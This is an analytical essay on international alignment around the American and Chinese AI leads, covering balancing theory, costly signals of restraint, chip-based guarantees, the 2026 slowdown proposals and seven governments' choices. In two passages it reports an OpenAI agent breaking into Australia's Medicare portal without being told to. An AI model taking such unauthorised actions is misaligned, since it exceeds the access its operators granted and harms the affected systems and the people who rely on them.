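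France is the most difficult case, because its leaders talked openly about wanting a multipolar world. Even so, it had prepared for possibly sending 15,000 troops to the Iraq war. It also privately suggested that the United States skip a second UN resolution, in which case France would state its disapproval but do nothing more to oppose the war. British Prime Minister Tony Blair needed the resolution for domestic reasons, so France and the United States clashed over it in public. A government trying to contain a dangerous superpower is unlikely to have considered helping it take over a country.

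The rebuttal is less conclusive about motives. Brooks and Wohlforth have good reason to discount talk of balancing, which takes little effort, but they concede that reliable inside information about such recent decisions was scarce. A French official could have disliked the war both because it was unwise and because success would encourage Washington to start others. Later events support them more clearly. The Iraq war went on for years, and France and Germany never moved from diplomatic obstruction to hard balancing. In 2009 France rejoined NATO's military command, which it had left in 1966.

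### Russia and China as the main exception

Russia and China drew closer, but slowly. In July 2001 they signed a friendship treaty, which according to Paul included an arms sale and agreements on their 4,300-kilometre border. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the treaty had no mutual defence clause. They argue that Russia exported arms mainly to keep its collapsing defence industry alive, and note that it tended to sell more advanced weapons to India than to China. After September 2001 both countries supported the American campaign in Afghanistan.

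Russia and China became much closer after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and Western countries imposed sanctions. Their bombers began joint patrols in 2019. In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the two governments declared a partnership with "no limits". Their trade grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024, which helped Russia withstand further sanctions. Iran supplied Russia with drones, and North Korea signed a defence treaty with Russia in 2024 and sent troops to fight on its side. But China and Russia still had no mutual defence treaty, and China did not send its army to Ukraine.

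Alexander Korolev classifies Russia's policy under Vladimir Putin as hard balancing. He groups theories of why states do not balance into six conditions that together would guarantee that no state does, and argues that the current system meets only one. If so, the United States has avoided opposing coalitions because several conditions were temporarily favourable, rather than because unipolarity permanently prevents such coalitions.

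Russia and China are the exception, but their case does not show which condition mattered most. Both could point to American conduct, such as the 2011 intervention in Libya, where a UN mandate to protect civilians ended with the fall of the government. Neither could treat American power as entirely distant, since NATO had expanded to Russia's border and American forces were stationed in Japan and South Korea. China had also become far richer, so resistance looked less futile. Russia's ambitions in Ukraine also contributed, because Russia needed partners when other states punished it for attacking its neighbour.

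### What each explanation implies for an AI leader

The four explanations give an AI leader different reasons to feel safe from a counter-coalition.

| Explanation | What the leader's safety depends on | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint and institutions | Its conduct | States move away after it breaks promises, although its lead and its forces have not changed |
| Distance | Being unable to invade | States within reach of its forces oppose it and more distant ones do not, even if it treats them alike |
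| Futility | The size of its lead | Opposition grows as rivals catch up, although its conduct has not changed |
| Delay or disguise | Little, in the long run | States pay a real price to limit its power, first through diplomacy and technology and later through military ties |

Whether the futility explanation applies to the United States in AI depends on whether computing power or model quality matters more. The US share of recently added AI computing power is even larger than its share of military spending was in 2004–05. If computing power is decisive, other states may again see little point in opposing Washington. But Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so a government that cares mostly about model quality could reasonably think a rival can catch up.

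Distance would still make other states less afraid of an American invasion, but not of American hacking or of losing access to American models. The precedent is less encouraging for China, which has land borders with 14 countries and territorial disputes with several of its neighbours. If it led in AI, it could not rely on distance to reassure its region. It would need either a lead too large to oppose or neighbours who trusted its restraint. A Chinese lead would therefore be a better test than an American one of whether restraint prevents balancing. If China behaved well and its neighbours still balanced against it, proximity would probably be the reason.

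### Why one case cannot settle the matter

The main difficulty in explaining why few states allied against the United States is that most of the proposed causes were present at once. In the 1990s the United States was distant, extremely strong and restrained towards other major powers. It had also inherited its alliances from the Cold War, so its partners only had to remain in them. An AI leader may have only some of these advantages, and there is no second unipolar power to study to learn which ones it could do without.

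The absence of a broad coalition against the United States does little to show which of the four explanations is right, because all four made that outcome likely. Suppose that in 1991 a scholar gave each explanation a 25% chance of being right. She also thought there was a 90% chance of no broad coalition by 2024 if the explanation was restraint, distance or futility, and a 70% chance if it was delay. After seeing no coalition, she should consider restraint, distance and futility about 26% likely each and delay about 21% likely.

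Changes within the period are more informative than the period as a whole, because some causes varied while others stayed the same. The United States sharply changed its conduct by invading Iraq in 2003, when its lead was near its height, and it kept its allies. But the size of the lead may have kept them from leaving, and a weaker leader could have lost its allies by acting the same way. China's later growth narrowed the lead, but American conduct and Russian ambitions were changing too, so the effect of the narrower lead is hard to isolate.

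Nuno Monteiro argues in *Unrest Assured* (2012), contrary to Wohlforth, that unipolarity was not peaceful. The United States fought in Iraq, the Balkans, Afghanistan and Libya. Weak states were therefore not safe from the leader even though no coalition formed against it, which matters to any small country asking what an AI leader might do if nobody opposed it. Foreign views of the United States have changed again since 2025, so researchers can again study how allies respond when a leader's conduct changes faster than its power or location.

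## Whether an AI leader can make restraint believable

After 1991 the United States kept its allies without ever having to show how it would act if nobody could resist it. A state with a large enough AI lead might reach that position. Researchers dispute whether AI could give any state such superiority, but a rival that expected the leader to gain it might attack before that happened.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reduce that danger. They define restraint as not threatening other states' survival, even with AI that would make such threats easy. They base their case on American self-interest, since a preventive war against a near-equal would do severe harm even to the winner. They write only about the United States, but China would face most of the same difficulties if it led in AI.

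### Why an ordinary signal fails

A leader may become much stronger (the power shift problem), and its rulers or their aims may change (the type shift problem). Both problems affect its promises as well as evidence about its intent. For example, a fine that would hurt the leader's economy today might be trivial once AI had made that economy many times richer.

In the earlier example, the benign state lost 2 by giving up an offensive force, and the aggressive state lost 9. If the prospect of domination makes being trusted worth 50 to the aggressive state, it gives up the force too, for a net gain of 41.

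A larger sacrifice of the same kind does not help. The benign state will sacrifice at most 2.5 times as much, because beyond that it loses more than the 5 it gains from trust. The aggressive state would lose 22.5 by matching it, which is still less than it would gain from being trusted. A signal would distinguish the two states only if the aggressive state lost more than ten times as much by sending it as the benign state did.

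### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals into four kinds, according to when a state bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Patell and Guest apply his scheme to AI. The table compares the four kinds in a hypothetical case where being trusted is worth 5 to either state, because it spares them a preventive war, and the aggressive state can later gain another 45 by dominating its rival. Each kind of signal has a cost of 60, and the table shows the choice the aggressive state faces once it can dominate.

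| Kind of cost | Example | When the leader pays | Result if it dominates | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Later, only if it breaks the promise | −15 | 0 |
| Sunk | Mobilising troops | Now, whatever it does later | −15 | −60 |
| Installment | Maintaining a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | −15 | −60 |
| Reducible | A refundable deposit | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | −15 | 0 |

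Sunk and installment costs fail because they reduce the aggressive state's payoff equally whether it dominates or shows restraint, so it still prefers to dominate. They also don't reveal whether a state is benign or aggressive. The benign state would accept a loss of up to 5 to be trusted and the aggressive one up to 50, so any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the benign one.

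Tying hands can work if the penalty is at least 45. A benign state can accept a penalty of any size because it never expects to incur it. To avoid a war, an aggressive state would make the same promise. The rival still could not tell which kind of state it faced, but neither kind would have a reason to attack.

Patell and Guest doubt that a leading state would face nearly enough punishment for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other governments punish bad faith by refusing later deals, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Ruling by force would still destroy a reputation that the leading state might value, but that is probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself.

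Reducible costs avoid this weakness because a leader that breaks its promise loses its deposit whether or not anyone is outraged. But the deposit has to be worth as much to the leader as domination, and states have almost no experience with such arrangements.

Patell and Guest also calculate how much risk of a type shift a rival would accept. Let p be the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, V the rival's loss if the leader dominates it, and c the rival's loss from a preventive war. The rival holds back only if pV ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V. If it would lose 100 from domination and 20 from war, it accepts a risk of up to 20%. This assumes the new rulers would break the promise despite the penalty. A penalty large enough to stop the aggressive state in the table would also stop a state that turned aggressive later, unless its new rulers valued domination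 more than the state in the table does.

### Raising the price of a broken promise

Domestic law could add to the consequences of breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter, since a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and so might not have covered an attack that AI systems completed within hours. Patell and Guest also suggest that the Defense Department, which can brief only a few legislators on some of its most secret programmes, should lose that option for weapons developed with AI.

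A rival could read laws meant to restrain an AI leader but could not see whether officials obeyed them. In 2025 the Trump administration bombed Iranian nuclear sites and said it did not need Congress's approval. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

China has no legislature that could realistically stop its leaders, so it would have to rely more on visible limits on its forces. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had a small arsenal and kept most warheads apart from their missiles, which made the promise easier to believe. The promise has not changed, but other governments have less reason to rely on it now that China's arsenal is growing.

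### Limits built into chips and models

A leader could instead remove its own ability to dominate, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A rival sure of the guarantee would no longer need to trust the leader's intentions, but it would have to inspect the leader's technology.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding to each AI chip a tamper-resistant processor that could report what the chip was doing or block work that broke agreed rules. They describe two kinds of promise it might support. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, for instance by capping the computing power used in training or by giving each side a veto over the other's chips. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but forbid it to undermine nuclear deterrents or deploy powerful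 new offensive weapons.

Leading states would prefer the sovereignty guarantee, which lets them keep most of the benefits of AI. A rival has good reason to refuse it, because by the time the leader discovered some unforeseen weapon, the rival might be too far behind to bargain. The rival would do better to demand a balance of power while it still had leverage.

Building the rules into hardware could also make leaving an agreement slower. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty after the required six months' notice. Under the strictest version of Aarne and Petrie's plan, no state acting alone could rewrite the rules on its existing chips. A state that wanted to escape the rules would have to manufacture unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react.

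A rival would have to verify that the processor had no hidden flaw, that factories built it as designed, and that the leader had no secret stock of ordinary chips. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the device would run only when both agreed. Inspecting finished devices catches large frauds more reliably than small ones. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Secretly training a large model would take many tampered chips, but one might be enough to smuggle a finished model out of the system.

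An agreement that capped only training would not preserve the balance, even with perfect hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and a state with more chips could do that research faster. The hardware is also immature, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

A developer could also write respect for other states' sovereignty into the document that defines how its models should behave, so that they would refuse to help with an attack even if the government asked. Developers cannot yet guarantee such behaviour. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without anyone at the company telling it to.

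A rival would have to check that a model refused and that nobody had retrained it since, because anyone with the model file can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The rival would also have to rule out a second, secret model and make sure that the first would not help build a successor without the limits. A leader could still turn an innocent scientific discovery into a weapon. Patell and Guest warn that if developers found a way to make every later model keep the same rules, people might be unable to correct those rules when they proved mistaken.

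### A deposit that the leader could lose

Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds a state's assets and returns them only if the state keeps its word. In January 1981, for example, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account controlled by Algeria's central bank, which released the money once Iran had freed its American hostages. That exchange was over within a day, but restraint has no end date, so a leader could behave well until it got its deposit back and then attack.

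They therefore favour a deposit that the leader can keep using. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and run them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To be reassured, a rival would have to verify what share of the leader's computing power was abroad and believe that the host would defy a superpower.

The deposit would also lose value over time. Suppose the leader's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. A deposit that starts at 30% of the stock falls to 12% after one year and about 5% after two, unless the leader keeps adding to it.

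Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed any participant to start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty may therefore depend on states willing to enforce it. A device that cut the power to the leader's military data centres after a first strike would not depend on other states, but the leader would worry that an enemy could trigger it with false evidence.

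### Sharing control and benefits

Allies might be able to restrain a leader from inside its AI project. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that the United States, allied democracies and leading companies build frontier AI together. It argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because American leaders would find it hard to win over several governments and companies in secret. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with rivals.

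In practice the allies might have little control. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions, notify or consult its allies, and keep the data centres on American soil. The allies could threaten to leave and withhold supplies such as Dutch chipmaking machines. But even if they had a formal veto, it might not last. In 1943 the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against other countries without Britain's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up the veto in 1948.

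China would have to verify that the allies could stop the project and that Washington was not running another one without them. It would also face the pooled resources of America, Europe and East Asia. Belfield lists a clear lead over any Chinese project as one advantage of his plan, and he thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage. In Walt's terms, the project is meant to improve the coalition's perceived intent, but it would also add to the coalition's aggregate power, and Beijing might well give more weight to the power.

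Sharing AI's benefits requires less of a leader and is better suited to reassuring secondary states. But access over the internet is easy to withdraw, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026. Belfield compares his project to the F-35 fighter, which allies helped pay for and build. Turkey was one of those partners until 2019, when the United States removed it for buying Russian air defences.

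A copy of a model in the partner's own data centre would be safer. Aarne and Petrie think their processors could let a partner run it privately without being able to copy or alter it. The partner would have to verify that the leader could not switch the model off remotely and was not keeping a much better one for itself. Chinese open-weight models pass the first test, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. None of this would do much to reassure a rival that feared for its survival, since a state can share medical discoveries and still build weapons.

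### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Amodei's plan as starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then moving to coordination among developers in democracies, and eventually including China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

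A leading state's decision to slow down could be a strong signal of restraint, because a state that planned to dominate others would need to keep its lead. But *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay proposing a slowdown also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

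These requests change how much of its lead a leader would lose by slowing down. Suppose a leader that is eight months ahead halves its pace for a year. If its rival continues at full speed, the lead falls to two months' worth of progress. If chip controls halve the rival's pace as well, the lead stays at eight months. An aggressive leader could accept a slowdown on those terms as easily as a benign one.

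Chinese officials and newspapers responded with suspicion, though their statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stoking fear and confrontation would only damage global AI governance, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. China Daily described the plan as partly an attempt to blunt China's advance, but also called for cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

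However, the plan's supporters had given them statements to cite. The essay warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world," a line quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Anthropic has also written that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists slower Chinese progress among the benefits of a slowdown that begins in the United States alone.

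Secondary states had more reason to welcome the proposal. Evaluators inside American companies could make accidents less likely, which would help Australia or Brazil whatever happened to China's position.

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." To a rival, his refusal should matter more than the executives' promises, because the government can overrule the companies and isn't bound by what they promise. The refusal gives other governments reason not to expect the American state to slow its companies down. It doesn't prove hostile intent, since a president who mainly wanted economic growth could say the same, and one planning to dominate China might have preferred to sound reassuring.

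Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These steps address accidents and misunderstandings, but neither limits what a state could do with a decisive lead. Patell and Guest do see some value in regular talks, because each side can renew its assurances when leaders or aims change and find out whether the other believes them.

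### What a rival needs and what a partner needs

The same measures can satisfy a secondary state but not a rival. Suppose they lower the perceived chance that the leader will dominate others from 16% to 10%. A secondary state that puts the other leader's chance at 13% now has reason to switch to the first, because it only has to decide which of the two is less dangerous.

By the formula above, whether 10% is low enough for a rival to do nothing depends on how much it would lose by acting. A rival that would lose 100 if dominated will not start a war in which it would lose 80, at either 16% or 10%. At both probabilities, it will order covert sabotage if that would mean a loss of 5, assuming the sabotage would work. The measures change its decision only for responses with a loss between 10 and 16, which might include a limited open cyberattack.

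Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance may be enough to prevent war. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy others. If the rival puts the probabilities of these at 40%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the overall danger is 12%. Measures that halve the last probability cut the overall danger to 6%. Restraint may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up or find an advantage elsewhere.

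The case against partial reassurance is that it relies on the rival's doubts, which could disappear when they are most needed. If a demonstration convinced the rival that the United States was certain to gain a decisive advantage, the first two figures would rise to 100%, and the danger would rise from 6% to 30% even with the measures in place. By then the rival might have little time to act, so it has a reason to act earlier, while it is still unsure. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not reassure a rival that was confident the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it.

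The argument for partial reassurance is stronger for open war, because a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a frightened government would hesitate to start one. It is much weaker for sabotage and hurried AI development, which are far less dangerous for a rival to attempt. A leader that took steps to reassure other states might keep its partners and avoid a war, but its main rival might still hack its laboratories and cut corners on safety to catch up.

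## How states aligned around the American and Chinese AI leads in 2025 and 2026

The years 2025 and 2026 come close to an experiment on how perceived intent affects alignment. The United States kept its lead in AI models and computing power, and its location did not change. But Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, raised tariffs on allies and rivals, and talked of making Canada the 51st state. If Walt is right, governments should have moved away from Washington, especially where opinion of it had worsened most.

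### Which countries people fear

Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (2025) reports a survey of 25 countries from the first four months of 2025. Respondents named their country's most important ally and greatest threat in their own words. Among the 24 countries outside the United States, the United States was the most common answer for ally in 12 and tied for first in three more. It was the most common answer for threat in six and tied for first in two others. Canada, Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and Kenya put it first on both questions.

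The Hill's *Majorities in Canada view US as top threat, top ally* reports that 55% of Canadians named the United States as their country's top ally and 59% named it as the greatest threat, so at least 14% must have named it as both. In 2019, only 20% had named it as the greatest threat, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. In Mexico, 37% named it as the top ally and 68% as the greatest threat.

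Russia was the most commonly named threat in eight of the ten European countries that Pew Research Center surveyed. People in Japan and Britain were among the most likely to name the United States as their country's main ally, according to ThePrint's *Canadians who see US as threat tripled since 2019, finds Pew survey*. In South Africa, 45% named China as their main ally and 28% named the United States.

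Opinion moved further in 2026. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) is based on interviews held between 8 February and 13 May. According to an Associated Press report carried by WRVO (2026), people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, including Canada and Mexico, and the United States more favourably in six. The United States and Israel went to war against Iran during the months of the survey.

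Favourability ratings are a poor measure of perceived threat, because people can dislike a country without fearing it. When YouGov (2026) asked about threats in June 2026 in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Britain and the United States, respondents most commonly saw Russia as the greatest threat. Answers to all these surveys may reflect tariffs or wars more than AI, and governments may not share the public's view.

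### What Washington and Beijing offered

Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the group's aim as reducing dependence on China.

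Pax Silica grew while opinion of the United States was worsening. Nine countries joined on 25 June 2026 according to Jewish Insider, or ten according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Washington had ordered the export controls that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. Either the new members were not very alarmed, or signing committed them to so little that their alarm made no difference. The second is plausible because the declaration is a framework for cooperation, not a treaty. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation, attracted 35 countries.

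Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of firms offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data centres, models and security, and federal agencies can help with loans and diplomacy. A government that buys such a package becomes more dependent on American suppliers, but the purchase is weak evidence of alignment because the package may simply be the best available.

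China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, and describes the purpose as international cooperation and the healthy development of AI. That purpose doesn't oblige members to restrict American technology. Xi Jinping also promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity, according to DW, so a poor country could have joined for that help alone.

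### How seven governments chose

The European Union, Canada, Britain, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Russia differ in location, wealth and relations with the two leaders. To code their choices, this comparison uses four categories:

- A government is *balancing* if it restricts a leader's technology, or joins a group meant to reduce dependence on that leader, and already saw that leader as a main danger.
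- It is *bandwagoning* if it joins the group led by the state it sees as its main danger.
- It is *hedging* if it relies on one leader's technology but makes a serious effort to build a substitute, or to improve relations with the other leader.
- It is doing *neither* if it sides with a leader it does not much fear, for protection or profit.

Evidence of what a government feared must predate its choice of how to align. Nearly every government funds some domestic AI, so a small programme does not count as hedging.

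**The European Union** hedged by buying from the United States while trying to depend on it less. In April 2025, the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan set aside €20 billion for up to five very large AI data centres. In a joint statement with Washington that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, so its new data centres would still depend on American suppliers. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the EU attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest, alongside Canada and Taiwan.

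**Canada** went further, but it also hedged. Its November 2025 budget gave about C$926 million over five years to computing power under Canadian control, and the next month it signed an AI cooperation agreement with the EU. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed in Beijing to lower tariffs on a limited number of Chinese electric cars. Days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. But Canada still runs its air defence jointly with the United States.

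**Britain** sided with Washington. It signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025 and Pax Silica in December. It also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, far less than the £31 billion that American companies had promised to invest. Because Britain fears Russia more than either AI leader, its policy is neither balancing nor bandwagoning. Someone who gave more weight to the Sovereign AI Unit, or to Prime Minister Keir Starmer's trip to Beijing in January 2026, could reasonably call it hedging.

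Japan is the clearest case of balancing. Its National Security Strategy of December 2022 called China its greatest strategic challenge. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Beijing then advised Chinese citizens not to travel to Japan. Japan signed Pax Silica the following month.

**India** had reason to fear China, because Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly border clash in 2020. But in August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi went to China for the first time in seven years. Washington agreed to lower the tariffs in early February 2026, and India signed Pax Silica later that month. ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026), whose title quotes the American official Jacob Helberg, covered the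 ceremony. India was also paying for shared computing power and for Indian companies to build their own models, so it is coded as hedging.

**The United Arab Emirates** aligned with the United States for chips and protection. In May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. The Emirates is also a member of Pax Silica, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Curbs on chips for the Emirates were relaxed after it gave support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). An Abu Dhabi university built its K2 Think model on one from China's Alibaba, but anyone could download Alibaba's model for free. The Emirates had little reason to see the United States as a threat, so its alignment is coded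 as neither balancing nor bandwagoning, though Schweller would call it bandwagoning.

**Russia** was balancing against the United States. Its foreign policy concept of March 2023 described the United States as the main source of hostile policy towards Russia. Around the start of 2025, President Vladimir Putin ordered his government and the state-controlled bank Sberbank to work with China on AI, and Russia became a founding member of China's organisation.

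| | Code | Nearer AI leader | AI leader it already feared more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Hedging | Neither is close | Neither; Russia was the main fear |
| Canada | Hedging | United States | United States |
| Britain | Neither | Neither is close | Neither; Russia was the main fear |
| Japan | Balancing against China | China | China |
| India | Hedging | China | China, along with Pakistan |
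| United Arab Emirates | Neither | Neither is close | Neither; Iran was the main fear |
| Russia | Balancing against the United States | China | United States |

### Which source of threat fits the choices

Aggregate power was the worst predictor of alignment. The United States was ahead of China in AI and in overall strength, so a theory based on power alone implies that all seven states should have opposed it. Only Russia did, and its quarrel with Washington began long before the American AI lead.

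Offensive capability is harder to judge. American models were the best at breaking into computer networks. That should have worried all seven states about equally, so it cannot explain why they chose differently. Chinese ships and missiles endanger Japan far more than Britain, but mostly because Japan is closer.

Proximity explains the alignments better. Japan balanced against China, the nearer leader, and Canada and India took some steps to depend less on the leaders nearest them, the United States and China respectively. Proximity doesn't explain why Russia sided with China, which it borders. It also explains little about the other three states, which are far from both leaders.

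Perceived intent best explains how these states aligned. Japan and Russia each opposed the leader they already considered hostile. Canada took more steps away from the United States than Britain did, and Canadians had become much more likely to see the United States as a threat. India fits less well because it improved relations with China while still distrusting it. But seven cases chosen for their variety are a very small test, and government strategies are an imperfect record of what leaders believe.

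Canada comes closest to the experiment described above, because its location stayed the same while its view of American intent changed. Even its response was modest. After the share of Canadians naming the United States as the greatest threat tripled, Canada added a budget item, signed some agreements with Europe and made a small trade deal with China. It stayed in every major alliance it had with the United States.

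The Canadian response may also have a commercial cause. American tariffs made Canadians see the United States as hostile, but they also gave Canadian firms a direct reason to look for other partners. Canada might have done much the same even if it had considered the tariffs an honest disagreement about trade.

### Protection, trade and the lack of alternatives

Other explanations do about as well as perceived intent in some of these cases. If states align according to their dependence on American protection, Japan, Britain and the Emirates should have sided with Washington whatever their publics thought of Trump, and they did. The study of Huawei's 5G equipment also found that military ties to the United States predicted policy better than distance from China. But the EU and Canada rely on American forces too, and both hedged. Protection seems to limit how far a state moves away from the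 United States, but it doesn't stop the state from looking for alternatives.

This explanation is partly compatible with Walt's, since a state that wants American troops out of fear of Russia is balancing against Russia. But such a state may follow American wishes on AI without comparing the American and Chinese AI leads.

Trade explains the timing of some decisions. India moved closer to Washington soon after the tariff agreement. In Mexico, 68% of people named the United States as the greatest threat, but the country sends most of its exports there, and its Congress approved higher tariffs on Chinese goods in December 2025. Mexico's tariff vote is closer to bandwagoning than anything the seven governments did. But trade does not explain Australia's decision to sign Pax Silica at the start, since Australia sells far more to China than to any other country.

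If commercial advantage were the main motive, governments would join whichever group offered them something, and many would join both. The Emirates' choices fit this pattern well. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing the membership lists of Pax Silica and China's organisation. A large overlap would suggest that governments see the two as sources of investment and technology rather than as opposing camps.

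No third group has formed around a European or Canadian model because states lack alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They think other states can realistically control where models run and what data they use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models. These states are instead trying to become strong in one part of the supply chain.

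The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs, which should give Europe leverage over both the United States and China. But the Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe bargains weakly because it has no cohesive industrial policy for chips.

A shortage of alternatives cannot explain which leader a state prefers, however, because Chinese open-weight models are an alternative to American ones. Japan could use them more widely but doesn't, for reasons that have more to do with China than with the models. Russia has fewer options because sanctions bar it from buying the best American chips, and it might have chosen China's organisation even if it had feared both leaders equally.

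### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also began to talk to each other about AI. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold government talks on it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first session in September during trade negotiations. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry included both measures in an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

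Berkowitz notes that the announcement did not make clear which incidents were serious enough to report. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website in the other country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

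Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is much vaguer than what Bessent described.

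The United States and China kept competing despite the talks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that American laboratories have to keep their lead and that Washington is tightening its limits on chips. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, except for companies headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

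The rule treated Singapore, one of the first signatories of Pax Silica, much like Brazil and Indonesia, which helped found China's organisation. Washington had a practical reason, since Chinese firms can rent chips in any of these countries. But a government that had joined Pax Silica hoping for reliable access to American chips would find the rule discouraging.

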